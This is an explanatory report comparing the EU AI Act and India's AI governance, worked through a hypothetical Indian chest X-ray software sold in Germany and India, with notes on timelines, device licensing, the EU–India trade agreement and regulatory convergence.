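The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Companies can sell "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring and in many medical devices, only if the systems meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Makers of chatbots and image generators have lighter duties, mostly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Makers of most other AI have few duties or none.

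The law firm Cooley describes the Act as applying globally to those who place AI on the EU market, so it covers Indian companies that sell AI there. It can also apply when people in the EU use only a system's output. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

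Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. They must document the model, share information with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

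*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Companies can rely on the Code if the Commission finds it adequate, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. The Code's safety chapter deals with evaluating powerful models, so it would be a natural starting point for the joint testing in the EU–India Strategic Agenda.

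The same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities and testing arrangements they needed. The new timetable follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on particular practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
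| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

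### India's rules

India has no general AI law. Its main policy text is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drafted them around seven principles. The principles include "People First", which covers human-centric design and human oversight, and "Innovation over Restraint".

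The committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It judged that existing laws cover many of the risks and that the government could fill gaps with targeted amendments. It preferred voluntary commitments by companies, a national database of AI incidents, and a new group to coordinate ministries and regulators, with the India AI Safety Institute giving technical advice. It did not rule out new laws if the risks change.

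Some of India's existing laws are strict. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, although the government gave companies 18 months from November 2025 to prepare for most of its duties. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government.

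The EU and Indian systems have come closest on labelling. The EU's transparency duties took effect six months after India's, and the EU also has a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm Cobalt. None of the TTC's AI pledges mentions labelling. Both governments seem to have acted independently because they were worried about deepfakes.

### A chest X-ray product in Germany

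Suppose an Indian company makes software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible tuberculosis or lung cancer for a doctor to check. It wants to sell the software to hospitals in Germany and India.

In Germany, the software is a medical device under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Before selling it, the company has to:

1. **Classify the software.** Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa. It goes into class IIb or III if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill a patient, as a missed cancer could.
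2. **Set up the organisation.** The company needs a quality management system and, because it is outside the EU, an authorised representative there.
3. **Collect evidence.** It prepares a technical file and a clinical evaluation showing that the software is safe and works as intended.
4. **Pass an outside check.** A notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated, carries out the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale.
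5. **Mark and register the product.** The company adds the CE mark, which declares that the product complies with EU law.

After the sale, it has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

The AI Act adds to this from August 2, 2028. The software is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside check. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component" in 2026, but that doesn't help this company, since its software is the whole product. The company will have to show that its training data suit the hospitals that will use the software and their patients, which could be difficult if most of the scans came from India. The software must also keep logs and allow a doctor to oversee it, and German hospitals will have to assign competent staff to that oversight.

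The company will not need a separate AI assessment, because under the amended Act the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirmed that this integrated procedure remains, but warned that its members might need a new designation under the AI Act. They have until January 28, 2028 to apply for it. If many of them are late, the company could struggle to find one to assess its software.

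The company also has a good reason to start selling early. If it lawfully sells one unit of this model in the EU before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may not last long for software that its makers often retrain or extend. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were first sold early, which could matter if the rule covers Germany's public hospitals.

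### The same product in India

The company needs a licence in India too. The government has regulated software as a medical device since 2020, under the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which sort devices into classes A to D. This X-ray software would probably fall into class B or C. A state authority licenses class B products, and the national drug and device regulator licenses class C. For either class, the company has to run a quality management system and submit technical documents and evidence of performance.

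After the sale, the company must report unexpected serious adverse events within 15 days and get approval for major changes to the product. The data protection law will cover the personal data in patients' scans. The AI guidelines are voluntary, so the company could ignore them without losing its licence.

For this product, the EU and India therefore differ less than the contrast between a strict EU and a light-touch India suggests. Both require approval before sale and monitoring afterwards. India has no separate set of legal requirements for AI, but the EU's will not apply to medical devices until 2028.

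The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may never apply in their present form. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify the device rules and change how the AI Act treats devices. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD as saying that the device rules would take precedence and the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into them.

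According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament had wanted something similar in the 2026 amendments, but the member states' preference for parallel requirements prevailed. The association now sees the device reform as the "critical vehicle" for its concerns. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on December 3, 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable because a hospital can't easily tell whether a diagnostic model has got worse.

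If the reform passes, the EU will regulate medical AI mainly through device law, as India does. The EU's requirements for AI would still be more detailed than India's, but the two systems would be more similar in structure, for reasons unrelated to the TTC.

### What the pledges change, and what convergence would add

The pledges change none of these steps. In July 2026, ministers agreed on an exchange on AI adoption, possibly in healthcare. It might help hospitals use such software well, but it would not get the company a licence any sooner. Three other measures could help the company more.

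**Common test methods** would let the company run one study and submit the results in both places. This is the most realistic of the three options because officials could develop the methods without changing any law. But regulators who agreed on every detail of the test could still reasonably disagree about whether to approve the product. For example, the software might catch 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. About half of the flagged scans would then be real cases in an Indian clinic where one patient in ten has tuberculosis, but fewer than one in a hundred would be in a German hospital where one patient in a thousand has it.

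Shared standards would go further. In the EU, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. If India used the same standard, the company could design its software and paperwork once for both markets. But the EU's AI standards are late, so India has little to align with yet.

The EU and India also disagree about standards in general. In EEAS's *EU Statement at the 8th Trade Policy Review of India* (2026), delivered a week after the TTC's July meeting, the EU's ambassador complained that India was imposing "burdensome conformity assessment procedures" for domestic standards that differ from international ones. She was speaking about trade in general rather than AI, but her complaint suggests that agreeing on standards would be difficult.

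An agreement under Article 39 of the AI Act would allow Indian testing bodies to do the work of notified bodies. They would have to meet the same requirements as European bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An Indian company could then have its AI assessed at home, probably at lower cost. India would not have to adopt the EU's rules for its own market, since its testing bodies would check exports against EU law.

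This would need a binding agreement, which the TTC's joint statements can't provide. It would probably not be enough for the X-ray company, because the body that assesses a medical device under the AI Act must also have authority under the device rules, so the EU would have to recognise Indian bodies for both. Such recognition can also end for political reasons. Switzerland lost its access for medical devices in May 2021, when the EU declined to update their agreement during a dispute over their wider relationship.

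### The free trade agreement

The EU–India free trade agreement would be binding, but as of December 5, 2026, the two sides have not signed it. They plan to sign it on December 16, and the European Parliament must then give its assent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026). The EU's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, expects the agreement to take effect in the first half of 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *India-EU FTA*.

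The trade agreement's digital trade chapter could affect AI through rules on source code, the instructions that programmers write. In 2022 the EU proposed that neither side could demand a company's source code as a condition of selling software. If that clause is in the final agreement, it would protect the X-ray company's code in Germany and a German competitor's code in India.

Such a clause could also hinder safety checks, depending on its exceptions. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only when documents and testing are not enough. The EU would therefore want an exception for regulators, and India would need one too if it ever introduced similar inspections. Even with a good exception, the clause would only limit what each government can demand from companies, not make their AI requirements more alike.

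### Will the two systems become more alike?

Some people expect India to move towards EU-style rules. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI regime would probably spread, as companies applied them worldwide and other governments copied them. The EU seems to see itself as India's teacher on regulation. In its 2025 proposal for the Strategic Agenda, the European Commission listed "robust regulation" among the EU's contributions to the partnership, and India's workforce, data and start-ups as India's.

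This argument has some merit. India's data protection law resembles the EU's in several ways, such as giving people rights to correct and erase their data. The X-ray company might also keep the logs and oversight tools it builds for Germany in its Indian version, because maintaining two products is expensive. But that would be due to the EU's market, not shared principles. India had accepted most of the EU's preferred terms for describing AI by February 2025, yet nine months later its committee still advised against a general AI law. The EU has since delayed its own rules, which makes them harder to recommend to others.

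Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, has argued for a "techno-legal" approach, which combines technical tools with existing law. If India keeps to this approach, the EU would do better to cooperate with it on testing, standards and research than to wait for an Indian AI Act. The AI items in the Strategic Agenda fit this view well.

The main objection is that testing protects people only if someone can act on the results, and the India AI Safety Institute can't take a product off the market. This matters less for the X-ray software, because the device regulator can refuse or withdraw its licence, than for a general chatbot, which has no comparable regulator in India. But India's approach can change. The government's labelling rules show that it will impose binding duties when it is worried enough about a particular harm.

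Others doubt that common principles mean much. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. He was writing about AI ethics in general, but the term "human-centric" illustrates his point. EU lawmakers use it to describe the aim of a law with large fines, while India's committee uses it in voluntary guidelines that favour innovation over restraint.

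The disagreement is public, though, because the EU and India have both published their rules and their reasons. Vague language also lets officials work together on testing without first settling whether India needs an AI law. The X-ray example suggests that the two sides disagree less about protecting patients than about whether AI needs a law of its own. The shared phrases are misleading when people treat them as evidence that the rules match, since a company that relied on them could find its product illegal to sell in Germany.
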